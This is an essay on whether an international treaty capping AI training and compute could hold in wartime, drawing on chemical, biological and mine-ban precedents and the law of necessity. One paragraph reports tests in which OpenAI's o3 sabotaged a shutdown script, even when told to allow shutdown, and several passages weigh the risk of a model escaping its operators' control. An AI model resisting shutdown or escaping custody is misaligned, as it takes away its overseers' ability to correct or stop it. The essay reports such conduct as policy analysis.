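Dodge and Hochberg make the strongest case against limits, published in July 2026 in the journal of the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank generally sceptical of arms control. They argue that the best defence against a sophisticated AI system is a better one, and that it is a mistake to treat AI, a general industrial capability, as a class of weapon that states can count and cap. The same model can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email, and an inspector would find nothing changed.

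They add that a treaty would bind the two sides unequally. American courts would enforce it against American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party would let its own developers ignore it. They cite Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations of arms agreements. They also argue that China would gain if everyone else slowed down, because it is behind in models and chips. They want the United States instead to move as fast as possible and to deny China chips, software and cloud access.

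Unequal enforcement is a serious concern, and a drafter has to address it with verification. But the claim that China "intends to cheat" is about motive and rests mainly on China's conduct in trade. Proponents of this claim also cite smuggled chips, and Chinese organisations renting restricted chips through cloud services, as evidence that nobody could enforce a treaty. If they are right, the embargo they propose on the same chips would also be evaded, and it would have no inspectors inside China.

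A second conflict is between controlling advanced AI and building it faster. Dodge and Hochberg describe tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. When explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that finding a way to control the spread of advanced AI is "incredibly important", but they also recommend building it faster and don't explain how that would keep such systems under control.

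### Do armies need new models or only existing ones?

Supporters of a training cap can reply that armies may use AI in a war without training more powerful models while it lasts. US forces attacked Iran with models that already existed. If a treaty had stopped larger training runs the month before, Maven would have worked just as well on the first day of the attack.

Armies would still want to adapt their models to new enemy equipment or tactics, and a compute cap can allow that. MIRI's limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training would let an army train a 70-billion-parameter model on about 240 billion more tokens (fragments of text), by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Adapting ChatBIT's model on a billion tokens would take less than a thousandth of the limit. Some newer methods, in which a model practises a task many times, use much more compute and could reach the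 limit.

This reply assumes that a treaty lets armies keep and run the models they have, that these models don't become obsolete during a long war, and that the enemy isn't secretly training something better. The last assumption matters most because much of the military demand for new training comes from fear of the other side's training. A cap that both sides could verify would therefore reduce the demand for new training as well as the amount of it.

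Controls on chips would matter to an army even if it trained no models. Running a model for thousands of officers takes a lot of computing power, and the army would want more of it as a war went on. A rule that closed data centres or opened them to foreign inspectors would affect operations at once.

The reply is weakest if a modest advance gives a decisive lead. Dodge and Hochberg cite an Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, that found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser in early 2026, one of them 27 years old. A state at war with an enemy that lacked such a model might use it to break into networks that older models couldn't. Existing models would then be a poor substitute, and even a small breach of the cap could decide the war. Each side would have a strong reason to cheat and to suspect the other of cheating. The war in Iran is some evidence that a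 lead in AI isn't decisive, because the United States had a large one and still didn't win quickly. But Iran could fight on with missiles and a blockade, and a war between two countries that depend on networks might go differently.

### Would a system that escapes control be useful to anyone?

The other reply is that an AI system beyond human control is useless as a weapon. A government can store nerve gas and decide when to use it, but it could not control a superintelligence that pursued its own aims, and the country that built one would be in as much danger as its enemy. MIRI's researchers take this as a reason for a ban stricter than that on any weapon, since countries would lose no military advantage by obeying it.

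American policy partly supports the view that militaries don't need the AI activities a treaty would restrict. NSPM-11 requires military AI to be "steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it. No army wants a weapon it can't direct. But the memorandum also orders agencies to research better methods of control, so Washington evidently expects to build powerful systems that it can direct. A government that trusts its own engineers more than the enemy's might conclude that it had to build such systems first.

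The reply therefore works only if governments share MIRI's view of the danger. Suppose a government at war thinks that breaking the cap would raise its chance of avoiding defeat by 20 percentage points, and that losing control of AI would be twice as bad as defeat. If it weighed only these two outcomes, it would break the cap unless it thought doing so would raise the risk of losing control by more than 10 percentage points. If it thought losing control would be ten times as bad as defeat, the threshold would be 2 points. MIRI's researchers put the risk from superintelligence far above either figure, but a defence ministry under attack may not.

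The argument also covers less than MIRI's draft would prohibit. Many existing models exceed the draft's limit, and armies use models of this class without losing control of them. MIRI sets the limit low partly because it is hard to know where the danger begins and because algorithms keep improving. These reasons support a safety margin, but they don't show that models within the margin are useless in war, and a commander could reasonably want one.

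Military demand therefore differs a good deal between the five kinds of obligation:

| Obligation | Military demand in war | Available substitutes | Can the restricted part be separated from the rest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on training | Moderate; high if the enemy may be training better models | Existing models, and adaptation below the limit | By size, yes; by purpose, no |
| Control of chips and data centres | High, because running models needs them too | Few | Poorly; the same chips train and run models for both sectors |
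| Limits on research | Low in a short war, higher in a long one | More chips, where the treaty allows them | Poorly; the same methods improve civilian and military models |
| Reporting and inspection | High demand for secrecy, which these duties reduce | Satellites and spies can replace some inspections | Partly, if military work stays at separate sites |
| Limits on deployment: superintelligence | Low if governments think it uncontrollable, very high if they think they can control it | Weaker models that people can direct | In principle, but nobody has an agreed test for it |
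| Limits on deployment: attacks without human approval | High, and likely to grow as the pace of fighting increases | AI advice with a human decision, at some cost in speed | Easy to define, hard to observe |

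## Permitted purposes and retained quantities under an absolute ban

Germs and toxic chemicals are about as hard to divide into military and civilian kinds as AI chips are. Vaccine makers grow dangerous bacteria, and plastics factories depend on phosgene, which killed more soldiers in the First World War than any other gas. Yet biological and chemical weapons are banned under absolute clauses, and both industries have continued to operate in peace and war. These two bans are the best evidence against the view that absolute wording must fail when civilians and armies need the same material.

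Weapon bans allow legitimate work through two kinds of exception. A permitted-purpose exception allows people to make or hold an otherwise banned item for listed purposes. A retention exception lets a state keep a limited quantity of the banned item, for example to train people who clear mines. An AI treaty could use either exception, but both rely on physical facts about germs, chemicals and mines that don't hold for software.

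### How a ban can attach to purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 parties, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Biological Weapons Convention*. Article I, reprinted by the National Academies Press, bans microbes and toxins whose type or quantity has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A laboratory that develops an anthrax vaccine may therefore keep live anthrax. But if it grew tonnes of the bacteria and dried them into a powder fine enough to reach the lungs, neither the powder nor the amount would fit vaccine work, and the bacteria would be a banned weapon. The convention sets no numerical limit, so the holder has to be able to justify what it has. The convention allows no justification for weapons and delivery equipment designed for hostile use.

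The Chemical Weapons Convention builds the exception into its definition of a chemical weapon. Any toxic chemical counts as one unless its holder intends it for a purpose that the convention does not prohibit, and the type and quantity have to fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. For phosgene at a plastics factory, it works like this:

1. Phosgene is toxic, so it starts out inside the definition.
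2. The factory intends it for making plastic, which is an industrial purpose, and that takes it out again.
3. The amount has to match. Plants usually make phosgene on site and use it up at once because it is dangerous to store, so tanks holding several months' supply would need explaining.
4. A shell designed to spread phosgene is a chemical weapon in its own right, even when empty.

The words "never under any circumstances" apply only to what remains after these steps, so when a war breaks out, no government has to suspend the convention to keep its plastics industry running.

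The criterion also covers chemicals that nobody had thought of when the convention was written. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent that was on none of the convention's lists. It was still a chemical weapon, because it was toxic and they meant to kill with it. This matters more now that AI can help design chemicals. Sofi (2026) writes in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering* that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has 193 member states, reported on such tools in March 2026. A new poison invented by a model will fall under the ban as soon as somebody makes it as a weapon. A compute threshold lacks this reach, because developers can stay below it by training more efficiently.

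### What soldiers may still do

The biological convention permits military work only if it is protective or otherwise peaceful, such as vaccinating troops or building detectors. The chemical convention is more permissive. It allows protection against chemical weapons, law enforcement (including riot control), and peaceful purposes such as industry, farming and medicine. It also allows military purposes that do not use a chemical's toxicity as a method of warfare. For example, an air force may use hydrazine, which is poisonous, as rocket fuel. Armies have many such uses for chemicals but few for germs, which probably explains the difference.

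The chemical weapons ban permits military uses of a chemical that do not depend on its toxicity, such as burning hydrazine as rocket fuel. A similar exemption would be hard to apply to general-purpose AI models, because the abilities that make them useful to a military are often the same ones that make them dangerous, namely planning, writing software and finding flaws in other people's software. The exemption would work for narrow systems, such as a model that predicts when helicopter parts will wear out, but those mostly fall below the compute thresholds anyway.

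Violators have also used purpose tests as cover. The Soviet Union ran much of its secret germ programme through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also made vaccines. In the late 1990s the CIA built and tested a copy of a Soviet bomblet for spreading germs, to learn how well it worked. American officials called this protective, but critics replied that the Biological Weapons Convention bans such devices whatever the reason for building them. In the war in Ukraine, the OPCW has found CS, a tear gas that police may lawfully use, in samples from the front line, although the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its use as a method of warfare.

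Governments did this because they wanted a weapon or some military advantage, not because the exceptions were too narrow for industry. A lawful use for the same material made their conduct harder to prove. The two conventions are therefore good evidence that an absolute ban can leave room for civilian life. They are weaker evidence that one can withstand military demand, since the major armies had largely lost interest in gas before they accepted the absolute clause.

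### Mines for training

Anti-personnel mines have no civilian use, but deminers need some to practise on. Article 3 of the Mine Ban Convention therefore lets a party keep or transfer mines to develop techniques for detecting, clearing and destroying them, and to train people in those techniques. The number may not exceed the minimum "absolutely necessary" for this work. Training soldiers to lay mines is not a permitted purpose, and the "under any circumstances" clause still forbids using a retained mine in combat.

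Most of the governments that addressed the point at the 1997 Oslo negotiations took the minimum to mean hundreds or thousands of mines, not tens of thousands, but they left this out of the text. In 2025, 62 parties were keeping mines under Article 3, according to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025), a summary of the yearly survey by campaigners for the ban. Bangladesh and Finland each held more than 12,000 and another 21 states each held more than 1,000, so these 23 states alone had at least 45,000. Finland has since left the convention.

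Many of these mines have gone unused for years. Earlier editions of the survey listed several governments, including Djibouti and Nigeria, that had not reported using up any retained mines since they joined the convention. Mines kept for training but never used for it are simply a stockpile. Yet the convention sets no limit on how long states can keep them, and each government decides for itself what is "absolutely necessary". Some governments do reconsider. Angola, for example, disposed of its last 511 retained mines in 2024.

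This laxity has done little military harm. If 12,000 mines were spread along Finland's border with Russia, there would be about nine per kilometre. ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) reports that politicians and officials in Finland and Poland intend to restart production, and that the three Baltic states plan to acquire new stockpiles. These five countries evidently need far more mines than a training stock provides.

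Mines that a party should have destroyed long ago are a bigger problem. Ukraine's deadline for destroying its stockpile passed in 2010, but its last reported stockpile was close to 3.4 million mines, which ICBL-CMC describes as "available for use". That is 75 times the minimum figure for the 23 largest holders of training mines. ICBL-CMC also reports growing signs that Ukrainian forces have used anti-personnel mines since 2022. Members of an AI treaty could similarly argue over one licensed model while older or undeclared ones stay in service.

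### Stricter limits for cluster munitions and nerve agents

The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008, which also has an absolute clause, repeats the mine rule with some changes. Article 3(6) allows a party to keep or acquire a limited number of cluster munitions for work on detection, clearance and destruction, and for developing countermeasures. The last purpose is openly military, since it lets an army fire a bomblet at its own armour to test it. Most parties keep none, but those that do keep some must report every year on their planned and actual use, with the types, quantities and lot numbers.

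Unlike these two treaties, the chemical convention sets numerical limits. The strictest apply to Schedule 1, a list of the most dangerous chemicals, such as sarin and mustard gas, which have almost no industrial use. A state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total at any time and acquire no more than one tonne a year, only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection. Most production must take place at a single small facility with reaction vessels of no more than 100 litres each. One other facility may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes, such as testing gas masks, and approved research, medical and pharmaceutical facilities may make up to 10 kilograms a year each. The convention backs these limits with declarations and inspections.

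A tonne of sarin could kill a great many people, but it is too little for a military campaign. It would fill about 200 of the M55 rockets that the US Army once stored, and the United States declared almost 28,000 tonnes of chemical agents. The one-tonne limit is enough for laboratories. It works because sarin's military value grows with the amount, and because making more takes precursors, equipment and time.

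### Where a purpose test fails for AI

A purpose test deals reasonably well with misuse. If a state trains a model to attack power grids, that purpose makes the project objectionable. But the danger that worries MIRI most does not depend on purpose. A company that trains a very capable model to cure cancer could lose control of it just as easily as an army could. Accidents at chemical plants are more limited, since a phosgene leak ends when the gas disperses.

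It is also harder to infer a state's purpose from its AI models than from its weapons stocks. Tonnes of anthrax in a vaccine laboratory would reveal a weapons purpose, but possession of a general-purpose model does not show how the state intends to use it. Mines pose a milder version of this problem. ICBL-CMC explains that the Soviet-designed MON-50 is lawful when a soldier sets it off by command and banned when the victim sets it off, for example by pulling a tripwire, which inspectors can look for.

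*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, compares its first article with the ban on blinding lasers, which doesn't try to stop anyone from making such a weapon by accident. The researchers want a rule that also prevents the accidental creation of superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test a model for that ability, so they rely on a limit on compute.

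Under Article II of the draft treaty, the parties "shall" assume that AI development aims at superintelligence if it breaks the draft's training limits without explicit authorisation from the treaty's technical body. A government could not defend itself by showing that the model was meant for hospitals or for shooting down missiles. The draft keeps the language of purpose found in the weapons treaties, but makes the legality of development beyond those limits depend on authorisation.

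Under the biological convention, holders are already expected to justify what they have. Under MIRI's rule, the justification has to come first and the technical body has to accept it. This suits wartime because a court or council would need only a figure for compute and a record of authorisations, and would not have to judge a fighting state's motives.

The presumption is dangerous when a violation is accidental. Suppose a company underestimates its compute and finishes a run 2% above the limit. Article IV already makes that a violation, whatever the company intended, but under the presumption the run also counts as an attempt to build something that could destroy humanity. The two governments could clear this up in peacetime, but in a crisis an enemy could cite the treaty to justify attacking the data centre. A drafter could reduce the danger by letting the accused state rebut the presumption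 for small overruns that it reports itself, provided that it stops the run and seals the model. The ban would remain absolute, since these overruns would still be violations.

### Why a limit on the number of models is weak

Limits on quantity are based on the assumption that each additional item costs something to make. ICBL-CMC cites a 2024 Ukrainian advertisement that offered simple anti-personnel mines for about $2.50 each for orders of 1,000. Ukrainian volunteers have also made mine parts on 3D printers. Even these cheap mines require explosives and assembly, and each explodes only once. A copy of an AI model costs almost nothing to make and can be used repeatedly.

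A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the parameters set during training. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 100 gigabytes. It fits on a portable drive, and someone could send it abroad in about 13 minutes over an internet connection of one gigabit per second. If a treaty let a state keep one copy, an inspector who found that copy could not tell from it how many others existed.

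Smallpox is the closest precedent because the virus, like an AI model, can be copied from a single sample. After the disease died out, governments agreed to keep the virus at only two laboratories, now in Atlanta and in Koltsovo in Siberia. The controls cover who holds the virus, where, and for which experiments. They set no limit in grams, which would have meant little. The controls have worked fairly well, but in 2014 American government scientists found six forgotten vials labelled as smallpox in a storeroom near Washington, and two still held live virus. Governments have also repeatedly postponed destroying the official stocks since the 1990s. A retained AI model would need similar controls, and it would be easier to lose track of than a vial, which has to be kept in a physical place such as a freezer or storeroom.

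Limits on chips help only a little, because a model needs far fewer chips to run than to train. The 100-gigabyte model would fit on two H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. The largest cluster that MIRI would leave unmonitored, 16 H100-equivalents, could therefore run eight stolen copies. That limit is also a guess, and it is twice what the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies called clearly safe, as the book's website notes. Scher and colleagues accept that if a model could cause a catastrophe just by running, a treaty would have to control running models as well as training them, which would take more invasive measures. This is one reason they want to stop before anybody trains such a model.

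### One retained model, term by term

Suppose a treaty caps training at 10^24 FLOP, and a government discovers that a company in its territory has secretly trained a model with 100 billion parameters on 8.3 trillion fragments of text. By the usual estimate, the training took 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the limit and about as much as OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120B. The government reports the breach and makes the company delete the model, but asks the other parties for permission to keep one copy. It wants to test whether such a model could break into its hospitals and power stations, so that it can fix the weak points before an attack. Mine clearers made a similar request in 1997.

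The computing budget shows what "absolutely necessary" could mean here. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each fragment of text. At that rate, a round of 1,000 attempted break-ins, each using a million fragments, would take about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, and five rounds a year would take 10^21 FLOP. At 40% of their full speed, two H100s could perform about 25 times that in a year, enough to allow for slow software but little else. The two chips would need about four years to retrain the model up to MIRI's limit for post-training.

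| Term | Condition | How a state at war could abuse it | What would reveal the abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Attacks on replicas of the state's own civilian networks | It keeps the flaws it finds and uses them against the enemy | Fewer reports of flaws to software makers; attacks abroad that use flaws found in the tests |
| Custodian | A civilian agency, with a foreign inspector holding a second key | An emergency law puts the agency under military command | New staff, or the inspector's expulsion |
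| Location | One named site with no outside connection | It moves the machine to a secret site, supposedly to protect it from bombing | Broken seals or a refused visit |
| Computing budget | Two H100s and 10^21 FLOP a year | It adds chips or runs the model around the clock | Sealed meters for electricity and running time |
| Copies | One in use and one sealed backup | An official copies the weights in a few minutes | Tamper-proof access logs, if they work; otherwise only a spy or a whistleblower |
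| Reporting | A yearly plan and monthly logs of every test | It withholds the logs as military secrets | The missing report itself |
| Expiry | Deletion after 12 months, or at once if the state goes to war | It keeps renewing the permit, or declares an emergency | A missed deletion date, but not a hidden copy |

A defensive purpose is hard to police because defensive testing also produces the means of attack. Hospitals in different countries run much of the same software, so a flaw that the agency finds at home probably exists in the enemy's hospitals too. A duty to tell the software's makers within, say, 90 days would help because the repair would protect both sides, though a state at war would be tempted to delay its reports.

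The custodian might also disobey its own government. President Nixon ordered the destruction of American toxin weapons in 1970. Five years later, investigators learned that a CIA official had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin in a vault, enough to kill thousands of people. Nobody had noticed the toxin because it took up very little room, and a model's weights take up even less.

Breaches of most of the other terms would leave a sign. An expelled inspector or a missing log doesn't prove that a government has misused the model, but the other parties would quickly learn that they can no longer rely on the arrangement. An official could break the limit on copies, however, without moving the machine, missing a report or using up any of the computing budget, and the rest of the terms depend on that limit.

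Wartime exceptions usually loosen rules, but this permit would end when war begins, because that is when the state would be most tempted to use the model for attack and when foreign inspectors would be least able to stay. The state would rightly object that it needs defensive tests most when an enemy is attacking its networks. The agency could prepare by doing most of its testing in peacetime, since the flaws exist before the war.

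Keeping the model outside the requesting state would be a better safeguard. A neutral country or the treaty's technical body could hold it, and governments could send replicas of their networks for testing. No one in the requesting state would have the weights, so there would be much less for its army to seize. Defence ministries would hate this arrangement, since the custodian would learn where their networks were weak. The US government has already told its agencies to keep the AI its forces depend on free of outside control. This kind of testing seems possible, if unpopular, for hospitals and power stations, but not for military networks.

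### Does any exemption undo the cap?

Some supporters of a cap think even these conditions would be a mistake. They also object to exemptions for international bodies, such as the Multinational AGI Consortium that Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed in 2023 as the only place allowed to build the most advanced systems. They argue that if nobody knows how to control a model above the threshold, it makes no difference whose laboratory it is in, and if people do know how, other governments will ask why they can't have one too. They also argue that a rule with no exceptions is easier to defend in public, much as a complete ban on gas weapons was easier to keep to than a partial ban would have been.

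If the United States kept one model for testing its defences, China would ask to keep one too, and each would suspect the other of having made copies. Every additional custodian would also be another target for thieves.

A retained copy would also shorten the time it takes to break the treaty. A state with 10,000 H100s could train the model in the example from scratch in about two weeks, so the copy wouldn't give a large country an ability it couldn't otherwise get. But if the chips were in monitored facilities, inspectors would have a chance to notice two weeks of forbidden training, while 13 minutes of copying might go unnoticed. The exemption would therefore remove most of the warning the cap is supposed to provide.

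However, under a treaty without any exemption, defenders would not know what they faced. States outside the treaty, criminals or cheats might have such models, and hospitals would have no way to prepare. Even MIRI, whose draft is about as strict as any, lets the technical body authorise exceptions for safety evaluations. The draft's compute ceiling is also lower than the compute used to train some models whose weights are already public, such as DeepSeek-R1, which Scher and colleagues put at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Because anyone can download DeepSeek-R1, a licence to keep one copy of a similar model would add almost no danger. It would also add little protection, since the agency could test with the public model instead.

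The objection is therefore weak near MIRI's ceiling and grows stronger the further the retained model exceeds those in public use. The difficult cases are in between, where a model finds flaws that public models miss but shows no sign of acting against the people who run it. The main risk there is misuse, which outside custody, a small computing budget and a short permit could reduce enough to make the tests worthwhile. None of the conditions in the table would be enough for a model that might escape its operators' control, because they all depend on the model staying where its custodian puts it. A treaty should allow no exemption for such a model, in peace or war. Until the parties have a test to tell these two kinds of model apart, they should refuse any request for a model well beyond those in public use.

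## Appeals to military necessity

A government that thinks it is losing a war may train or keep a model that a treaty body has refused to license, and plead that it had no choice. International law contains four versions of that plea. Politicians often call them all "necessity", but their conditions differ, and an "under any circumstances" clause doesn't affect them all in the same way.

### The four pleas

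| Plea | Conditions | Who judges it | Effect of an absolute clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military necessity, in the law of war | The measure is needed to defeat the enemy, and the rule makes an exception for such measures | The commander at the time, a court afterwards | Excludes it |
| State of necessity, in Article 25 of the articles on state responsibility | A breach is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril, does no serious harm to an essential interest of the other parties or of the world as a whole, and comes from a state that did not help to cause the peril | The state at first, then any court with jurisdiction | Excludes it, almost certainly |
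| Fundamental change of circumstances, in Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties | The change affects an essential basis of the state's consent, the parties did not foresee it, and it radically transforms what the state still has to do | The other parties, who may object; then negotiators, conciliators or a court | Probably excludes war as such; lawyers disagree about the rest |
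| Self-defence, in Article 51 of the UN Charter | An armed attack has occurred, the response is necessary and proportionate, and the state reports it to the Security Council | The Security Council, or a court with jurisdiction | Leaves the right to fight, but not by the banned means |

Military necessity makes an act lawful where the rule allows for it, whereas a state of necessity only excuses a breach, and only while the peril lasts. The treaty stays in force, and the state may owe compensation. A fundamental change of circumstances suspends or ends the treaty itself, so a government that expects a long war will prefer that argument.

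The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility bar a state from pleading necessity where the obligation it broke excludes that plea. The Commission's commentary extends this to treaties that don't mention necessity but were made for emergencies. Courts have also been strict about how certain the danger must be. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's plea of necessity for abandoning its half of a dam project on the Danube. Hungary feared for Budapest's drinking water, but the Court found the danger too uncertain and said that a state is not the sole judge of its own necessity. A government that broke a cap on AI training because an enemy's next model might lead to its defeat would face the same objections.

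In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the ICJ considered self-defence and concluded that states had not meant environmental treaties to impose "obligations of total restraint" in war. An absolute clause is the plainest way for states to show that they do intend total restraint. But the judges split seven to seven over whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons when its survival was at stake, and the president's casting vote left the question open. The Court had found no treaty that banned nuclear weapons outright, so it was not deciding whether a state could break one. Its hesitation still suggests that judges would be reluctant to hold a country to a treaty when compliance would threaten its survival.

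### The Hostages judgment

In 1948 a US military tribunal at Nuremberg judged Wilhelm List and other German generals in the Hostages case. Their troops in the Balkans had shot thousands of civilians in reprisal for partisan attacks, up to 100 for each German killed. The tribunal held that "military necessity or expediency do not justify a violation of positive rules", and that an army must obey them even if that means losing the war. This contradicted some German jurists, who had taught before 1914 that the necessities of war override its rules.

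The judges did, however, acquit one of the generals, Lothar Rendulic, on one charge. While retreating through northern Norway in late 1944, Rendulic had the houses and harbours of Finnmark destroyed because he expected Soviet troops to pursue him. They never did, and the tribunal accepted that in hindsight the destruction looked unnecessary. But the Hague Regulations forbid destroying enemy property unless the necessities of war imperatively demand it, and the judges found that Rendulic had honestly believed, given what he knew, that the destruction was necessary.

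A commander cannot plead military necessity for breaking a rule that has no exception for it, though a rule with such an exception may excuse any honest mistake. The usual reason for denying the defence is that states already weighed their military needs when they wrote the prohibition, so an officer may not weigh them again. This reasoning applies to an AI treaty only if its drafters considered war, and an absolute clause is good evidence that they did.

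### Ukraine suspends the mine ban

On 29 June 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree to leave the Mine Ban Convention. *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (Petrenko, 2025) quotes the ministry's statement, which includes three of the four pleas. The ministry argued that Russia, which is not a party, had gained an "asymmetric advantage" by using mines on a huge scale, and that nobody could have foreseen this when Ukraine ratified the convention in 2005. It also argued that the ban restricted Ukraine's right of self-defence, and that leaving the convention was "necessary and proportionate" because the country's survival was at stake.

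A withdrawal would not have taken effect until the war was over, so the government chose suspension under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention instead. Parliament approved the suspension on 15 July with 299 votes, and the government notified the UN on 18 July. The suspension lasts until Russia's aggression stops completely (Bereziuk, *Ukraine will suspend participation in the Convention*). The government's one-sentence notice, which the UN circulated as *Ukraine* (2025), cites the Vienna Convention without specifying an article or giving reasons.

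According to the explanatory note to the bill, suspension would permit "unlimited use of necessary types of weapons" until the threat had passed, after which Ukraine intends to comply again. Two lawyers at Ukraine's defence ministry, Inna Zavorotko and Oleksii Plotnikov, defend the decision in a personal capacity in the Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine’s Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025). They concede that the outbreak of war can hardly justify suspension by itself, since states made the convention for wars. They rely on two other changes cited in the note. One is the failure of the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against Ukraine. The other is the alleged intention of Russia's leaders to exterminate the Ukrainian nation. Ukraine had also asked in 2016 and 2018 for a solution to the problem of an attacker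 outside the treaty, and they say it received no reply.

Few governments objected individually. According to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025) on the members' meeting that December, Belgium, Austria and Switzerland sent objections to the UN on 17 October, Norway on 20 October and Colombia on 4 December. Ireland sent its objection directly to Ukraine. France, New Zealand, Australia and Britain sent communications or statements, but the report does not call these objections. The Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland submits objection to Ukraine's suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025) argues that the convention makes no provision for suspension and that even a withdrawal takes effect only after the fighting ends. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) added that a suspension could amount to a reservation, which the convention also forbids.

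Ukraine did not attend the meeting, held in Geneva from 1 to 5 December, as Abramson (2026) notes in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. *States Parties Affirm* (2025), by the mine-clearance charity Norwegian People's Aid (NPA), reports that after "challenging negotiations" the members affirmed that the convention "does not allow the suspension of its operation". They called on Ukraine, "as a State Party", to engage with them, and invited it to a dialogue. They imposed no penalty, and Zavorotko and Plotnikov had already pointed out that such a meeting has no power to judge violations.

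Ukraine's suspension of the Mine Ban Treaty still stood on 3 December 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), an anonymous online article. In June 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Statement on compliance to the Mine Ban Treaty intersessional meeting* (2026) said that Ukraine had not filed its annual report and that several sources, including the social media accounts of Ukrainian military units, pointed to the manufacture and use of mines. It said this would be a clear violation if confirmed. At the same meeting, NPA congratulated Lebanon, which had joined the convention during a conflict on its own territory.

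The other parties rejected Ukraine's legal argument partly because of the "under any circumstances" clause, but the clause does not seem to have kept mines off the battlefield.

### Can a country at war plead changed circumstances?

In *Challenging Ukraine’s Mine Ban Treaty “Suspension”* (2025), Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School’s International Human Rights Clinic argue that states cannot invoke Article 62 of the Vienna Convention in war. They rely on Article 73, under which the convention does not prejudge questions that arise from "the outbreak of hostilities between States", and quote a legal commentary that takes this to mean that war falls outside Article 62. They add that Ukraine could have foreseen a war of some kind when it joined a treaty that applies "under any circumstances".

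Robert Kolb, a law professor at Geneva and former Red Cross lawyer, is less categorical in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026). He rules out nearly all of the Vienna Convention's grounds for suspension. The other parties had not consented, no later treaty had replaced the ban, Russia could not breach a treaty it had never joined, and compliance was difficult but possible. The remaining ground is Article 62, which covers a fundamental change of circumstances. Kolb says its conditions are so strict that no international tribunal has found them met since the Vienna Convention entered into force. But Ukraine might argue that it accepted the ban on the assumption that it would never face an enemy free to use mines. The legal test is whether the parties actually foresaw the change, not whether they could have foreseen it.

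Even so, Kolb concludes that the suspension could not take effect at once. Article 65 requires a state to notify the other states and deal with their objections, and customary law at least requires it to consult them. A lawyer might instead treat suspension as a lesser form of withdrawal, on the principle that whoever may do more may do less. Suspension would then have to wait until the war ended, as withdrawal does, so it would not let Ukraine lay mines while it needed them.

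The argument from Article 73 goes too far, because the article leaves open how, if at all, hostilities affect a treaty. Customary law therefore governs the question, and at least one regional court has accepted war as a change of circumstances under that law. In 1998 the European Union's Court of Justice upheld the suspension of a trade agreement with Yugoslavia because of the fighting there, although it checked only for manifest errors. It also held that the detailed procedure in Article 65 is not part of customary law. The argument from Article 73 may therefore help Ukraine, because if war takes the case out of the Vienna Convention, other governments may also lose the right to object within three months, which Human Rights Watch and the clinic were urging them to use.

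They have the better case on foresight, even if "could have foreseen" is the wrong test. The mine ban's drafters did foresee war, since they wrote a rule about withdrawing during one. Ukraine says that this war is on a different scale, but it joined knowing that Russia had not. It also stayed in the convention after Russia first attacked in 2014. Although it had already missed its deadline for destroying its stockpile, it cut the stock from about 5.6 million mines in 2015 to 3.4 million in 2020. Under Article 45 of the Vienna Convention, a state can lose the right to plead changed circumstances if it knows the facts and acquiesces in the treaty remaining in force. Ukraine could answer that the 2022 invasion was a new fact. It could also say, with some justification, that the rule penalises a country for continuing to destroy mines while under attack.

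### Why AI duties are more exposed

Kolb also distinguishes bans on use from bans on production, which matters more for AI than for mines. The Mine Ban Convention is primarily a disarmament treaty, which controls what states make and store, but it is also partly a law-of-war treaty, because it forbids using the weapon. States write rules on use for war, so a government can hardly claim that war was an unforeseen change. A ban on production is less secure, since a state may have accepted it because it was at peace and expected to remain so. Kolb therefore suggests that states "perhaps" can't invoke war to escape the ban on use, but leaves the question more open for the rest of the treaty.

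Nearly everything in an AI treaty concerns development and would fall on the weaker side of that line. Only some limits on deployment, such as a rule against attacks without human approval, resemble a ban on use. The text of the mine ban is somewhat reassuring, because the same absolute words apply to production, stockpiling and use, and on a natural reading they mean the same thing for all three. But the drafter of an AI treaty shouldn't have to rely on that reading being accepted.

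A second gap concerns breaches by other parties, which Ukraine's case did not expose because Russia was outside the treaty. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, a serious breach by one party may entitle others to suspend a treaty. Article 60(5) makes an exception for provisions that protect "the human person" in humanitarian treaties, and Kolb thinks it would probably cover the mine ban. It is doubtful that the exception would cover a training cap. Landmines have identifiable victims, the kind of people humanitarian law developed to protect. A training cap protects everyone a little, including the citizens of the country that wants to break it, and its opponents would call it ordinary arms control. If they were right, each side could lawfully suspend the cap once it proved that the other had cheated.

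In *States Should Protect Civilians, Defend International Law*, Human Rights Watch (2025) warned that if one state suspends a treaty, others may suspend their own duties toward that state. Mutual suspension of a training cap would be the race that the treaty exists to prevent, whereas suspending a mine ban in reply would be odd, since the ban mainly protects civilians in the places where armies fight.

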